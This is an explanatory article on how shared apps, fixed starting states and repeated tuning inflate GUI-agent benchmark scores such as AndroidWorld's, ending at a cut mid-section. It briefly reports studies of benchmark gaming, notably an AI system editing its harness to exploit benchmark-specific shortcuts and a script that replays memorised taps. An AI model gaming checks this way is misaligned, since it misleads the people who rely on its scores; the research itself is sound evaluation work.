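# Benchmark contamination from shared apps in the training and testing of GUI agents

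## Mobile agents and the apps they are trained and tested in

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface by looking at the screen and tapping, typing or swiping. For example, an agent asked to add a meeting for Tuesday at three opens the calendar, fills in the form and saves the entry. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a test of whether the agent completed it. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempted tasks for which the agent passes the test.

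In machine learning, contamination means that a model has been trained on material from a benchmark, so its score overstates what it can do elsewhere. GUI agents are subject to a looser form of contamination, because developers often train an agent in the same apps the benchmark uses, even if the tasks differ. Part of a high score may then come from knowledge of those apps, such as where a particular note-taking app puts its save button. That knowledge is of little use to someone who uses a different app. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from Android phones, especially from one benchmark, AndroidWorld.

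### How an app becomes a test

The agent works in a loop. At each step the model receives the instruction, a screenshot and some record of its earlier actions, and it outputs one action, such as tapping a point on the screen, swiping, typing text, going back or declaring the task finished. The phone carries out the action, and the loop repeats with the updated screen. Many agents also receive the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. The sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

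To test mobile agents, researchers need an emulator, a reset and a checker. The emulator is a program that imitates a phone, so a laboratory can run hundreds of copies on ordinary servers. The reset returns each copy to a known starting point. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) fixes the phone model, the Android version and the version of every app, and sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 before each task. The checker is a short program that inspects the phone during or after the attempt. It mostly checks files, databases and settings rather than the screen, so an agent can use any method that leaves the right note or calendar entry at the end.

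*Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AndroidWorld task for the note-taking app Markor: "Create a new note named {file name} with the following text: {text}". This sentence is a task template, and filling its two blanks with different values, such as "groceries" and "milk, eggs", produces different task instances. The values are set by a random seed, a number that fixes the random generator's output. The same seed always gives the same instance, and a new seed usually gives a new one. The checker receives the same values and looks for a file with that name and text. For a longer template that also asks the agent to send the note by text message, the checker gives half the credit for the file and half for the message.

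AndroidWorld has 116 templates spread over 20 apps. Its designers say millions of goals are possible, but Gu and colleagues found that 38 templates yield no distinct instances when the seed changes. The seed can still affect scores considerably. The best agent in the original paper scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three different seeds, so a gap of a few percentage points between two agents on a single run means little.

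Three other benchmarks come up often in this literature. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AndroidLab*, offer 138 tasks in nine apps, among them a clock, a map and an expense tracker. Everything runs offline on phone images with a history of use already loaded, and the checker matches elements of the screen against a list of sub-goals. (For the 45 tasks that ask a question, a language model compares the agent's answer with the correct one.)

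*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) emphasises realism instead, with 340 tasks in 68 English and Chinese apps, mostly third-party. It also runs the apps on emulators, which are restored from saved snapshots. But some apps keep their data on a company's server, so a person has to clean up by hand after each round, for example by unsubscribing from channels. Success is also harder to establish. The benchmark's automatic judge combines text matching with a multimodal model. Its F1 score against human evaluators, which penalises both missed and false successes, is 90.5% for single-app tasks and 84.5% for tasks across several apps. The most recent of the three, MobileWorld (2025), adds tasks in which the agent has to consult the user or call outside tools.

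### Two ways to train an agent

In supervised fine-tuning, developers record successful runs, usually performed by people, and train the model to reproduce each recorded action given the screen that preceded it. Even a small dataset can improve performance substantially. AndroidLab fine-tuned six open models on 726 recordings, 6,208 steps in all, from the nine apps in its own benchmark. The average success rate on that benchmark rose from 4.59% to 21.50% for the text-only models and from 1.93% to 13.28% for those that read screenshots. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the model gets little practice in recovering from its own, a known weakness of the method.

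Online reinforcement learning lets the model make those mistakes. The agent attempts tasks in live emulators, a checker or a judging model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Every step of an attempt receives the weight (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, and each step gets a weight of about +1.73 in the successful attempts and −0.58 in the failed ones. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore needs many attempts at tasks that the agent completes only some of the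 time. For *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs more than 1,000 environments at once to supply these attempts.

### Why developers train where they test

Reinforcement learning needs an app environment, meaning a set of installed apps that software can reset and score thousands of times without human help. Few exist. AndroidWorld (Rawles et al., 2024) listed only two earlier ones for Android, Mobile-Env with one app and B-MoCA with four. AndroidWorld's own apps are either open-source or part of Android, need no login and keep their data on the phone, and each task has a hand-written checker. SPA-Bench illustrates what can happen when these conditions are not met.

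In *AppVLM*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) call AndroidWorld the only environment for app control with a built-in reward. AndroidLab also has one, but there were few such environments. The alternative is to have a large model judge each attempt, which they describe as slow, costly and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

The benchmarks also come without training sets, a complaint Gu and colleagues make about the field as a whole. AndroidLab is only a partial exception, because its training recordings come from the same apps as its test. AndroidWorld lists reinforcement learning and the generation of training and test data among the uses of its random task instances. Training in AndroidWorld is therefore a legitimate use of it, but the resulting score is hard to interpret.

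MobileRL used 2,000 tasks from AndroidWorld and 1,103 from AndroidLab for training, then tested its models on the same two benchmarks, where every app was familiar from training. The full training raised the score of one starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 27.6% to 72.0% on AndroidWorld and from 10.1% to 42.5% on AndroidLab. A second, larger model reached 80.2% on AndroidWorld and 53.6% on AndroidLab.

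### Checking the documented cases

Gu and colleagues write that some earlier systems were trained and tested on the same tasks, and they give AppVLM as an example. Papoudakis and colleagues, who developed AppVLM, describe the same thing. They started with a small model fine-tuned on AndroidControl, a public dataset of human demonstrations, and had it attempt every AndroidWorld task several times. They kept the attempts that passed the checker, ran more attempts at tasks with fewer than ten successes, and fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts. They then tested it on 82 of the 116 tasks, leaving out those that did not suit their set-up, such as drawing and answering questions. The success rate rose from 11.4% to 37.8%.

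The test used three seeds, but Papoudakis and colleagues describe no rule that kept those seeds out of training, and for templates that never vary, no choice of seed could keep the test tasks out of training. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on AndroidControl in predicting single actions in unfamiliar apps fell from 65.4% to 62.2%. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the decline largely to differences in format, such as pauses that one dataset records and the other does not. That explanation is plausible, so the drop is weak evidence of over-fitting to AndroidWorld, but it isn't evidence of transfer either.

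Gu and colleagues' second complaint is that some systems generate their own training tasks without checking them against the test. They direct it at a system by Yang and colleagues and at *MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *MobileGUI-RL* let an agent explore an emulator and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write an instruction that would explain each path the agent took. This produced 1,251 candidate tasks. A filter then simulated each task in text and kept the 436 that the agent seemed able to finish.

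That filter checks feasibility. Shi and colleagues don't describe comparing the 436 tasks with AndroidWorld's, and their training emulator is named AndroidWorldAvd, which suggests but doesn't prove that the benchmark's apps were on it. So the complaint seems fair, though how much it matters is less clear. Their smaller model gained 8 points on AndroidWorld, from 22.0% to 30.0%, but 16.3 points on the general tasks of another benchmark, Android in the Wild. If leaked AndroidWorld tasks were the main source of the gain, one would expect the larger gain to be on AndroidWorld.

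V-Droid's training overlap with AndroidWorld is harder to determine. The agent lists the possible actions on each screen and has a fine-tuned model score them one by one. According to a note beside its entry on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard, its training data consist of apps and tasks from the benchmark. *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) indirectly supports the claim about apps. It calls AndroidWorld its in-domain test, and the only apps it reports excluding from training are those of its two other benchmarks, AndroidLab and MobileAgentBench. The paper is less explicit about the tasks. The instructions came from public datasets and from a language model that worked from app-store descriptions, and the paper does not mention AndroidWorld's templates as a source.

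Their results allow a rough comparison. As the training set grew from 9,000 to 110,000 pairs of good and bad actions, the success rate rose from 15.0% to 59.5% on AndroidWorld and from 17.0% to 49.0% on MobileAgentBench, whose apps were excluded from training. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the difference between the gains of 44.5 and 32 points doesn't measure how much shared apps contribute. Still, 32 points is a large gain in unfamiliar apps, and it is evidence against attributing the AndroidWorld scores to familiarity alone.

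### Scores on AndroidWorld

The best agent in the 2024 paper, which prompted GPT-4 Turbo and involved no training, completed 30.6% of the tasks. People completed 80%. V-Droid's 59.5% was a record in March 2025, and MobileRL passed the human figure by a hair that September. Since then the highest scores have come from systems of several cooperating components. A closed one called AGI-0 reached 97.4% before the end of 2025, and in February 2026 Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, reported 100% for mobile-use, the agent of the company Minitap. That is the highest score to date. (They also call it the first to surpass human performance, although their own table lists six earlier systems above 80%.)

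Favreau and colleagues built their agent on general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and describe no training of their own in AndroidWorld, but they did use the benchmark to refine the agent's design. Their first version solved 64% of the 116 tasks. They sorted the 42 failures by hand, designed a fix for each kind, and ran the same tasks again. Some of the fixes, such as checking that typed text has appeared in its field, should help in any app. But an agent corrected against a particular test will tend to do better on that test than on a new one, so a perfect score on AndroidWorld poorly predicts performance in unfamiliar apps.

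Agents can also score much lower than their published figures when other groups run them. *AndroidFlux* (2026) gives a published score of 97.4% for FinalRun, which it describes as AndroidWorld's original agent with added app knowledge, but 71.55% for a fresh run. Its fresh runs of the other systems with published scores came within eight points of those scores. *Coati* (2026), which introduces the Coati agent, compares several agents under identical conditions. Coati averages 86.5% over three trials, while FinalRun scores 59.9%. FinalRun's three scores on the same benchmark therefore span 37.5 points, even though the apps did not change. Several of the training gains reported above are smaller than that, so a before-and-after comparison is meaningful only when one group has run both tests on the same set-up.

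## What it means for training and test to overlap

Even a careful comparison of an agent's scores before and after training doesn't show what the agent learned. How far a gain carries over to other apps depends on what the training and the test had in common.

### Six levels of overlap

Training and test can share anything from an exact sequence of taps to just a type of app. The table lists these overlaps from narrowest to widest, with invented examples based on the note-taking app Markor.

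| What training and test share | Task in training | Task in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and starting state | Create the note "groceries" in an empty folder | The same request in the same empty folder, so the same taps work |
| Task instance | Create "groceries" with the text "milk, eggs" in an empty folder | The same request, but the folder already holds twenty notes |
| Task template | Create "groceries" with the text "milk, eggs" | Create "packing" with the text "socks, charger" |
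| Elementary function | Delete the note "groceries" | Delete the two oldest notes |
| App | Create and delete notes in Markor | Change the order in which Markor lists notes |
| Kind of app | Create a note in Markor | Create a note in a different note-taking app |

If an app always starts in the same state and responds the same way, an agent can succeed by repeating from memory the taps that worked in training. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues warn in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) that any score from a benchmark with fixed starting states partly reflects how many of the test's trajectories the agent may have seen in training.

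A different starting state forces the agent to use what is on the screen, even if the instruction is identical. The agent can still enter the file name and text from memory. New values prevent that too, but the order of the steps stays nearly constant for a template this simple.

An elementary function is a single operation that a user would recognise, such as deleting a note. *OpenMobile* (2026), which presents a system for generating training instructions for mobile agents, contains an example of overlap at this level. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must record an audio clip and save it. The most similar generated instruction is to set the same recorder to Wav format and stereo, then record a short clip. The tasks differ, but an agent trained on the longer one has practised nearly everything the test requires.

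The levels aren't perfectly nested. Deleting a note works much the same way in Markor and its competitors, so training and test can share a function without sharing an app. An agent can also train in Markor without ever using the function that a test task needs. A full description of the overlap therefore has to list functions and apps separately. App-level overlap means that apps from the test also appear in training, whatever the tasks.

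### Disjoint contexts, shared apps

Reinforcement learning researchers can formally describe a split between training and test using a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. The contextual version adds a context, c, which is chosen before an attempt begins and stays fixed until it ends. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the context to the seed or ID number that selects a level in a computer game. The context determines everything except the available actions. On a phone, it determines what the screen shows at the start, what each tap does and what counts as success.

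The experimenter then picks one set of contexts for training, C_train, and one for testing, C_test. The agent learns only in C_train, and its score is its average reward over C_test. When the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, this average is the success rate.

The survey's definition allows the training and test sets to overlap. In its main example, the game collection Procgen, agents train on 200 fixed levels of a game and are then tested on the full range of levels, including those 200. Gu and colleagues, who apply the framework to phones, require that no context appear in both sets (C_train ∩ C_test = ∅).

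The strength of this condition depends on how a context is defined. Suppose each context is a triple of app, template and seed. Two triples differ if any entry differs, so (Markor, create a note, seed 4) and (Markor, create a note, seed 35) are different contexts. An experimenter could train on one, test on the other and truthfully report that the contexts were disjoint, even though both used the same app and template.

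Gu and colleagues built a split of this type from AndroidWorld, with 16 seeds for training and three others for testing. It has 1,149 training instances and 234 test instances, and no instance occurs in both sets. Both sets nevertheless draw on the same 78 templates and the same 17 apps. To exclude app-level overlap, the condition has to apply to the apps themselves:

apps(C_train) ∩ apps(C_test) = ∅

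Gu and colleagues treat instances, templates and apps as separate notions of context and make a split for each. The gains from training shrink as the split becomes stricter. Their app split satisfies the condition above, for example by training on a calendar and testing on a camera. But training in one calendar app and testing in another would also satisfy it, even though the two apps do the same job. A report that training and test contexts are disjoint is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level at which they are disjoint.

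### Inflation

Inflation is the part of a benchmark gain that would not appear on comparable tasks in apps absent from training. Let B₀ and B₁ be the success rates on the benchmark before and after training, and N₀ and N₁ the success rates on comparable tasks in new apps. Then

inflation = (B₁ − B₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

In an invented example, an agent completes 30% of a benchmark's tasks before training and 58% afterwards. On comparable tasks in apps it never trained in, it goes from 24% to 37%. It gains 28 points on the benchmark and 13 in new apps, so the benchmark gain is inflated by 15 points, a little over half. Someone who uses different apps would still get the 13-point improvement.

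The final scores differ by 21 points, but 6 of those points were there before training, perhaps because the new apps are harder to use. Subtracting one gain from the other removes this initial difference. Reinforcement-learning researchers more often report a generalisation gap, which is the average reward in the training contexts minus the average reward in the test contexts. This gap includes the initial difference. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the size of the gap may mean little if the rewards on the two sides aren't comparable, and that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero. An agent that learned nothing likewise has no inflation, so inflation is useful only alongside the gain in new apps.

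Subtraction also fails when the starting score is near the top of the scale. If the agent had started at 90% on the benchmark, it could have gained at most 10 points there, and the calculated inflation might have been negative even if the agent had memorised every menu.

The estimate is noisy too, since it combines four success rates. With 100 tasks in each set, one attempt per task and independent outcomes, the standard error in the example is about 9 points, and the 95% interval is roughly −3 to 33 points. Using the same tasks before and after training should narrow the interval somewhat, but D'Oro and colleagues point out that tasks within an app tend to succeed or fail together, which widens it.

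The definition depends heavily on the word "comparable". *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable standard, under which tasks in two apps are the same if the goal, the values filled in, the starting state and the condition for success all match. "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" is one task in every clock app, provided the checker tests for an enabled alarm for that time at the end, however the app stores it. The benchmark includes a task in an app only if a person could complete it there with the same six basic actions that the agent has. It compares trained agents' scores in different apps, so it measures the cross-app gap, which is the change in success rate when the same task moves to another app of the same kind. Measuring inflation would also require each agent's scores from before training.

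This standard works only between apps of the same kind, which affects the measured inflation. If an agent trained in Markor and all the new apps are also for taking notes, any general note-taking skill counts towards the gain in new apps. If the new apps are a camera and a music player, that skill helps less and the inflation will probably be larger, but the tasks can no longer match one to one. The experimenter can then only balance their difficulty, as Gu and colleagues did.

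Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, divide a gain in nearly the same way for a different problem. They study harnesses, the instructions and code around a language model, in a setting where an AI system keeps editing the harness to raise its benchmark score. They write the gain on the published benchmark as

G_rel = G₀ + Δ

where G₀ is the gain that survives once shortcuts peculiar to the benchmark stop working and Δ is the remainder. In a test on 21 software tasks, they altered the formatting of the problem reports and the order of fields in the tool output, and left the tasks alone. One optimised harness had gained 8.57 points over the original harness. Under the altered format it kept 3.81 of them.

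There are few tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the reasoning applies directly to phones. Holding back some tasks would not have exposed the shortcut, because they have the same format as the rest. Tasks in the same app also share a format. Every new Markor task has Markor's menus, so success on new Markor tasks can't rule out that an agent depends on those menus.

### Leaks, repeated tuning and declared specialisation

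*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes three ways a test can influence a model. Samples from the same source may end up in both the training and test sets. Test items may be near-duplicates of training items, which a search for matching text can miss. Developers may also query the same test so often that its results shape the system. App-level overlap is most like near-duplication, except that the similarity is in the task's surroundings, so an agent may have trained on every app in the test without having seen any of the test's tasks.

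The usual detection methods are of little help when training and test share apps but not tasks, because they all concern the test items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: comparing the wording of test items with the training data, estimating statistically whether the model has seen an item, planting random strings in the test and checking whether the model can complete them, and using test data from after the model's training cutoff. A developer who trained an agent on thousands of original Markor tasks could pass all four checks.

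For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability being tested. To address contamination, the paper recommends that designers build detection tests into the benchmark, hold back a set of items, and investigate whether the source materials or similar data already appear in common training sets. The last recommendation matters most for GUI agents, because the apps are the source material. Held-back tasks from the same apps would show whether an agent had memorised the other tasks, but not whether it had memorised the apps' menus. The paper also warns that memorising "closely-related information" can undermine a test even if the model has never seen the items. An app's layout seems a fair example, although the review is not about GUI agents.

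Repeated tuning is a separate problem because it can raise a score without any training, as it did for Minitap's agent on AndroidWorld. Bean and colleagues describe a slower, field-wide form, in which researchers keep the methods that suit a popular benchmark and drop the others.

The damage from such reuse may be smaller than expected. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets in 2019 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. This result is reassuring about tuning but much less so about shared apps, because the researchers collected the new images using the original procedure. The equivalent for AndroidWorld would be new tasks in the same 20 apps.

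Finally, a developer may train an agent for a fixed set of apps and say so. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a paper on data leakage, describes a similar case with ink strokes, where data from one pen may appear in both training and test. Such overlap is acceptable if the test should resemble the samples the system will later be used on. Whether there is a leak depends on how the task is defined. For an agent that will run only in the apps it was trained in, the benchmark gain is the relevant figure and needs no correction.

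### Why shared apps weaken the evidence

The argument against taking these gains at face value has four premises: developers or readers treat the score as evidence about apps in general; training in the test's apps teaches the agent facts specific to those apps; those facts raise the score; and one cannot tell from the score alone how much they contributed and how much general skill did. If all four are true, a benchmark gain does not establish an equal gain in other apps. The argument does not determine the size of the inflation, which could be one point or thirty.

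A score may not be meant as evidence about apps in general, since a product may only need to work in known apps. A company whose staff all use one calendar and one expense tracker has no reason to care how its agent does in others. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. New examples of the same problem are enough for a very narrow claim, but a claim about a whole domain, such as using the web, needs new tasks.

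The paper illustrates this with STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard with a score of 35.8%. WebArena has 812 tasks on clones of six websites, and STeP's developers hard-coded procedures for them. For instance, the agent opens a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed suffix to the web address. Hard-coding is sensible when tasks are fixed and known in advance, but the paper calls the resulting score misleading as a measure of how well the agent handles real websites.

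The objection holds only when the claim is limited to named apps, not when it is general. Benchmark designers often don't make clear which kind of claim they intend. *AI Agents That Matter* classifies eight benchmarks as covering a whole domain, and only one of them had suitable held-out tasks or even a stated plan for them.

Menus, search fields and confirmation dialogs work similarly in most Android apps, so practice with them should help everywhere. V-Droid's gain of 32 points in apps excluded from its training suggests that much of the learning is general in this way. The premise that training teaches facts peculiar to the apps fails only if nearly all the learning is general. In their strictest split, Gu and colleagues found that success on the training tasks kept rising after success in new apps had levelled off. The later training must have taught the agent something specific to the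 training tasks or their apps, though the curves don't show which.

An agent may also learn such facts about an app but not need them, because it sees the screen at every step and, if capable, can find the save button by looking. This seems the strongest of the objections, and it should get stronger as agents improve. It is weaker when the screen gives no hint of what to do, as when a long press opens a hidden menu or an icon has no label. Searching also takes steps, which benchmarks limit. Gu and colleagues found that a little extra training in the unfamiliar apps raised success there, which is some evidence that app knowledge still helps.

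The last premise is true of a single score but not of several scores compared with each other. If two agents trained in the same apps for equally long, they are roughly equally familiar with them, and a difference in their scores probably has another cause. A developer can also measure the inflation by testing in new apps. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend separately testing any ability that interferes with a measurement and adjusting for it. None of this helps someone who has only a leaderboard. The AndroidWorld leaderboard ranks agents that trained in the benchmark's apps alongside agents built on general-purpose models with no such training.

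### Hard cases

If a new version of Markor moves the save button, part of what an agent learned from the old version is now wrong. Held-out apps are meant to stop app-specific facts from raising the score, so whether the new version counts as held out should depend on how many of those facts are still true. After a minor update nearly all of them are, so the new version should count as an app the agent was trained on. A completely redesigned version may be closer to a new app.

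Testing agents on updated apps is also useful in itself. *AI Agents That Matter* observes that an agent isn't very useful if it books flights today but breaks when the website changes its layout. AndroidWorld can't reveal that weakness because it fixes the version of every app.

Training and test can overlap even when the apps have different names. Open-source apps often have forks that look almost identical, and an agent that has trained in one has in effect trained in the others. Tran and colleagues profiled candidate apps on six properties of the interface, such as the depth of navigation and the number of main screens, and dropped near-duplicates. They did this to get more variety, but it also guards against held-out apps that are nearly identical to training apps. Simulated copies of real apps can also create overlap, since training in the copy may teach the agent the layout of the original.

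An agent that explores the test emulator before it sees any test instructions is a less obvious case. Exploring reveals no test tasks, and a person with a new phone might well do the same, but the agent can learn where every menu leads, so this is full app-level overlap. The exception is an agent that explores every new app it meets, including those on a user's phone. Exploration is then part of the ability under test, and adapting to an app at test time is a legitimate way to score higher.

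*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in MobileWorld, which has test tasks but no training set. A program first tapped clickable elements at random in the emulator and saved screens it reached. This gave 365 target screens from 14 apps, 313 for training and 52 for validation. The agent, MAI-UI-8B, was then shown an image of a target screen and had up to 15 steps to reach it. The reward measured how closely the agent's screen matched the target, with 80% of the weight on the underlying list of screen elements and 20% on the image. Training used neither the benchmark's instructions nor any other written task.

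After 80 training steps, Lei and colleagues tested the agent on the 117 MobileWorld tasks that require only the screen. Its success rate rose from 27.5% to 30.8%. This 3.3-point gain is about four tasks and could easily be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of around 4 points.

If the gain is real, leaked instructions can't explain it, because training and test shared no instance or template, at least in the form of a request. A target screen might still happen to be one on which a test task ends. Training and test did share the environment and probably many elementary functions. The agent may have improved at getting from one screen to another in any app, or it may have learned where things are in those 14 apps. Lei and colleagues report no phone test outside MobileWorld, so the size of the inflation is unknown, and it could account for the entire gain.

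They did test for transfer in two text-based simulations. A small language model trained first by the same method in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and then on ordinary tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Its average success rate in ALFWorld was 89.4%, compared with 86.1% without the ScienceWorld stage and 86.9% when that stage used ordinary tasks. The differences are small, but they suggest that practice in reaching target states can help in an environment the model has not explored. The corresponding experiment on a phone would train the agent on target screens from some of MobileWorld's apps and test it in the rest.

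## Memorised action sequences and fixed starting states

The narrowest kind of overlap occurs when a test starts exactly as a training run did. Researchers encountered this in video games before GUI agents were common. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing AI, originally started each game in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent could therefore score highly by memorising one good sequence of actions. Their remedy was sticky actions, where the game has a fixed probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, but an agent that reacts to the screen can adjust.

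*Dopamine* (2018) presents a software framework for reinforcement learning and compares two agents with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, but both agents still learned, and the better one stayed ahead. The lower scores don't measure how much the agents had memorised, because sticky actions also make the games harder to control.

### A script that never looks at the screen

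D'Oro and colleagues tried the same kind of memorisation on computers and phones. They ran a frontier model on a benchmark, saved one successful sequence of actions for each task the model solved, and put the sequences into a script of about 1 MB. For each task, the script repeats the saved taps, typing and scrolling in the same order, without ever receiving a screenshot.

| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
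|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

In *OSWorld*, each of the 369 tasks has its own prepared starting state and checker. The script's lead of half a percentage point there is about two tasks, so it effectively matched the model. Its lead of 8.8 points on MobileWorld is larger but still only about eight tasks, because D'Oro and colleagues used 96 of that benchmark's 201 tasks. They left out the rest mostly because those tasks depended on outside services that were unavailable or unstable.

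The script fails on DigiWorld because the starting conditions there change from one attempt to the next. OSWorld and MobileWorld return each task to the same state, apart from small irregularities. (Even OSWorld is not perfectly fixed over longer periods. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, notes that its maintainers update it continuously, and a recording made before an update may not work after it.)

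The model's 70.6% on OSWorld is also no longer a leading score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. A script recorded from a stronger model would probably score higher, because a script's score depends on how often its source model succeeds.

### Why replay's expected score equals pass@k

A script that blindly replays a model's recorded actions can outperform the model because the model is inconsistent. The model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, but the script repeats the successful attempt every time. D'Oro and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with fixed starting states, the script's expected success rate equals the model's pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

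Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the source solves task i with probability pᵢ. It makes k independent attempts at each task. All k attempts at task i fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. In every other case there is a successful recording, and the recording will succeed again because nothing in the environment has changed. The script therefore solves task i with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over the tasks gives

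expected success rate of replay = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] = pass@k

Take three tasks that the source solves with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its own expected success rate is 0.50, however often it runs. Replay does better as the number of recorded attempts grows:

| Attempts recorded (k) | Task with p = 0.9 | Task with p = 0.5 | Task with p = 0.1 | Replay's expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
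| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.651 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.00 |

With three attempts, most of the improvement comes from the middle task, because the source already solves the easy task nearly every time and usually fails all three attempts at the hard one. Replay's expected score is never lower than its source's, because if the chance of failing once is q, the chance of failing k times is qᵏ, which is never larger than q. More attempts don't help on a task the source can never solve, but if the source has some chance on every task, enough attempts will bring replay's expected score as close to 100% as one likes.

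This result is a problem for reporting pass@k on a static GUI benchmark, because a program that cannot see the screen has the same expected score. Researchers took the measure from code generation, where a developer can sample ten programs, test each separately and keep the one that works, without any harm from the nine failures. On a phone, a failed attempt may already have sent a message to the wrong person, so D'Oro and colleagues argue that success on a single attempt is what matters.

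Some training methods, such as AppVLM's fine-tuning on its own successful runs, start from recorded successes, much as the replay script does. A model trained this way still sees the screen and may learn far more than a list of taps. But if the test repeats a starting state from training, a success could come from memorised taps or from more general skill.

### Changing the starting conditions

D'Oro and colleagues built 15 Android apps for their benchmark, DigiWorld, among them a bank, a music player and a food-delivery service. Its 387 scenarios are task templates, such as sending a given amount of money to a given person. The values in the template, the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the opening screen can all change between attempts. Each app has about ten sets of stored data, ten themes and ten opening screens, so a task with its template values fixed can begin in up to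 1,000 ways. The benchmark has more than 3.2 million configurations.

Combining settings freely would produce many broken tasks, such as a payment of $200 from an account that holds $50. Before any agent runs, programs therefore rule out impossible tasks and make sure that records added for a task fit the data already in the app. They also run the checker on the starting state and drop the combination if the task is already complete.

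An agent that follows a fixed plan can fail when only the opening screen changes. *WorldGUI* (2025), a desktop benchmark with varied starting points, gives the example of a menu that is already open. An agent that clicks the menu as planned, without noticing that it is open, will close it.

The script still solved only a few simple DigiWorld tasks, such as logging out or showing the contacts list, where the right button stays in the same place. It failed almost completely on tasks such as searching and filtering, where the correct taps depend on the stored data.

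D'Oro and colleagues also measured how each kind of change affects models that do look at the screen. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect. For example, the same payment, with the same contacts and opening screen, might appear once in a light theme and once in a dark one. They then averaged the absolute differences in success rate. The table gives the averages for Claude.

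| What changes | Example | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the task | Send $50 or $200 | 18.6 points |
| Stored data | 3 contacts or 50 | 17.1 points |
| Visual theme | Light or dark | 16.1 points |
| Opening screen | Home or settings | 14.4 points |

Across the three models, the averages ranged from 9 to 21 points, and no single kind of change always had the largest effect. The effect also varied greatly between apps. For Claude, changing the theme shifted the success rate by 5.1 points on average in one shopping app and by 30.8 points in the video app.

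The 16-point difference for Claude with a dark theme should not be read as a drop in success, since a change can help as well as hurt. Much of the difference is also due to chance. If an agent's true success rate is 50% in two configurations and it attempts each three times, the measured rates will differ by about 31 points on average. Most DigiWorld configurations are much easier or much harder than that for current models, which makes the noise smaller but still considerable. Using results with three attempts per configuration, D'Oro and colleagues attribute most of the variation between configurations of a scenario to chance. After they correct for it, the remaining standard deviation is about 5 points.

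In a talk about the work, D'Oro said that frontier models often perform worse when only the theme or the opening screen changes, and that they do badly in the worst cases. The corrected estimate supports a milder claim, that such changes probably matter a little in most tasks and perhaps a lot in some. A few attempts per configuration are too few to identify those tasks reliably.

Other tests have found that agents are sensitive to an app's appearance and contents. *OpenApps* (2025) offers six simple apps with adjustable appearance and data. Agents were fairly consistent within one fixed version of an app, but their reliability could vary drastically between versions. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) kept each app's structure fixed but varied its content to suit different user profiles. Six agents attempted the same tasks for each user, and success differed by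 up to 9.31 points between the users for whom agents did best and worst. Selecting the wrong item was a common error.

One of the six, MAI-UI, completed 53.4% of the tasks overall, but only 25.8% of the task types for every user. Part of that drop is expected, since an agent that succeeds half the time by chance will rarely succeed for every user. Even so, success with one user's data is weak evidence of success with another's.

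### What AndroidWorld's seeds change

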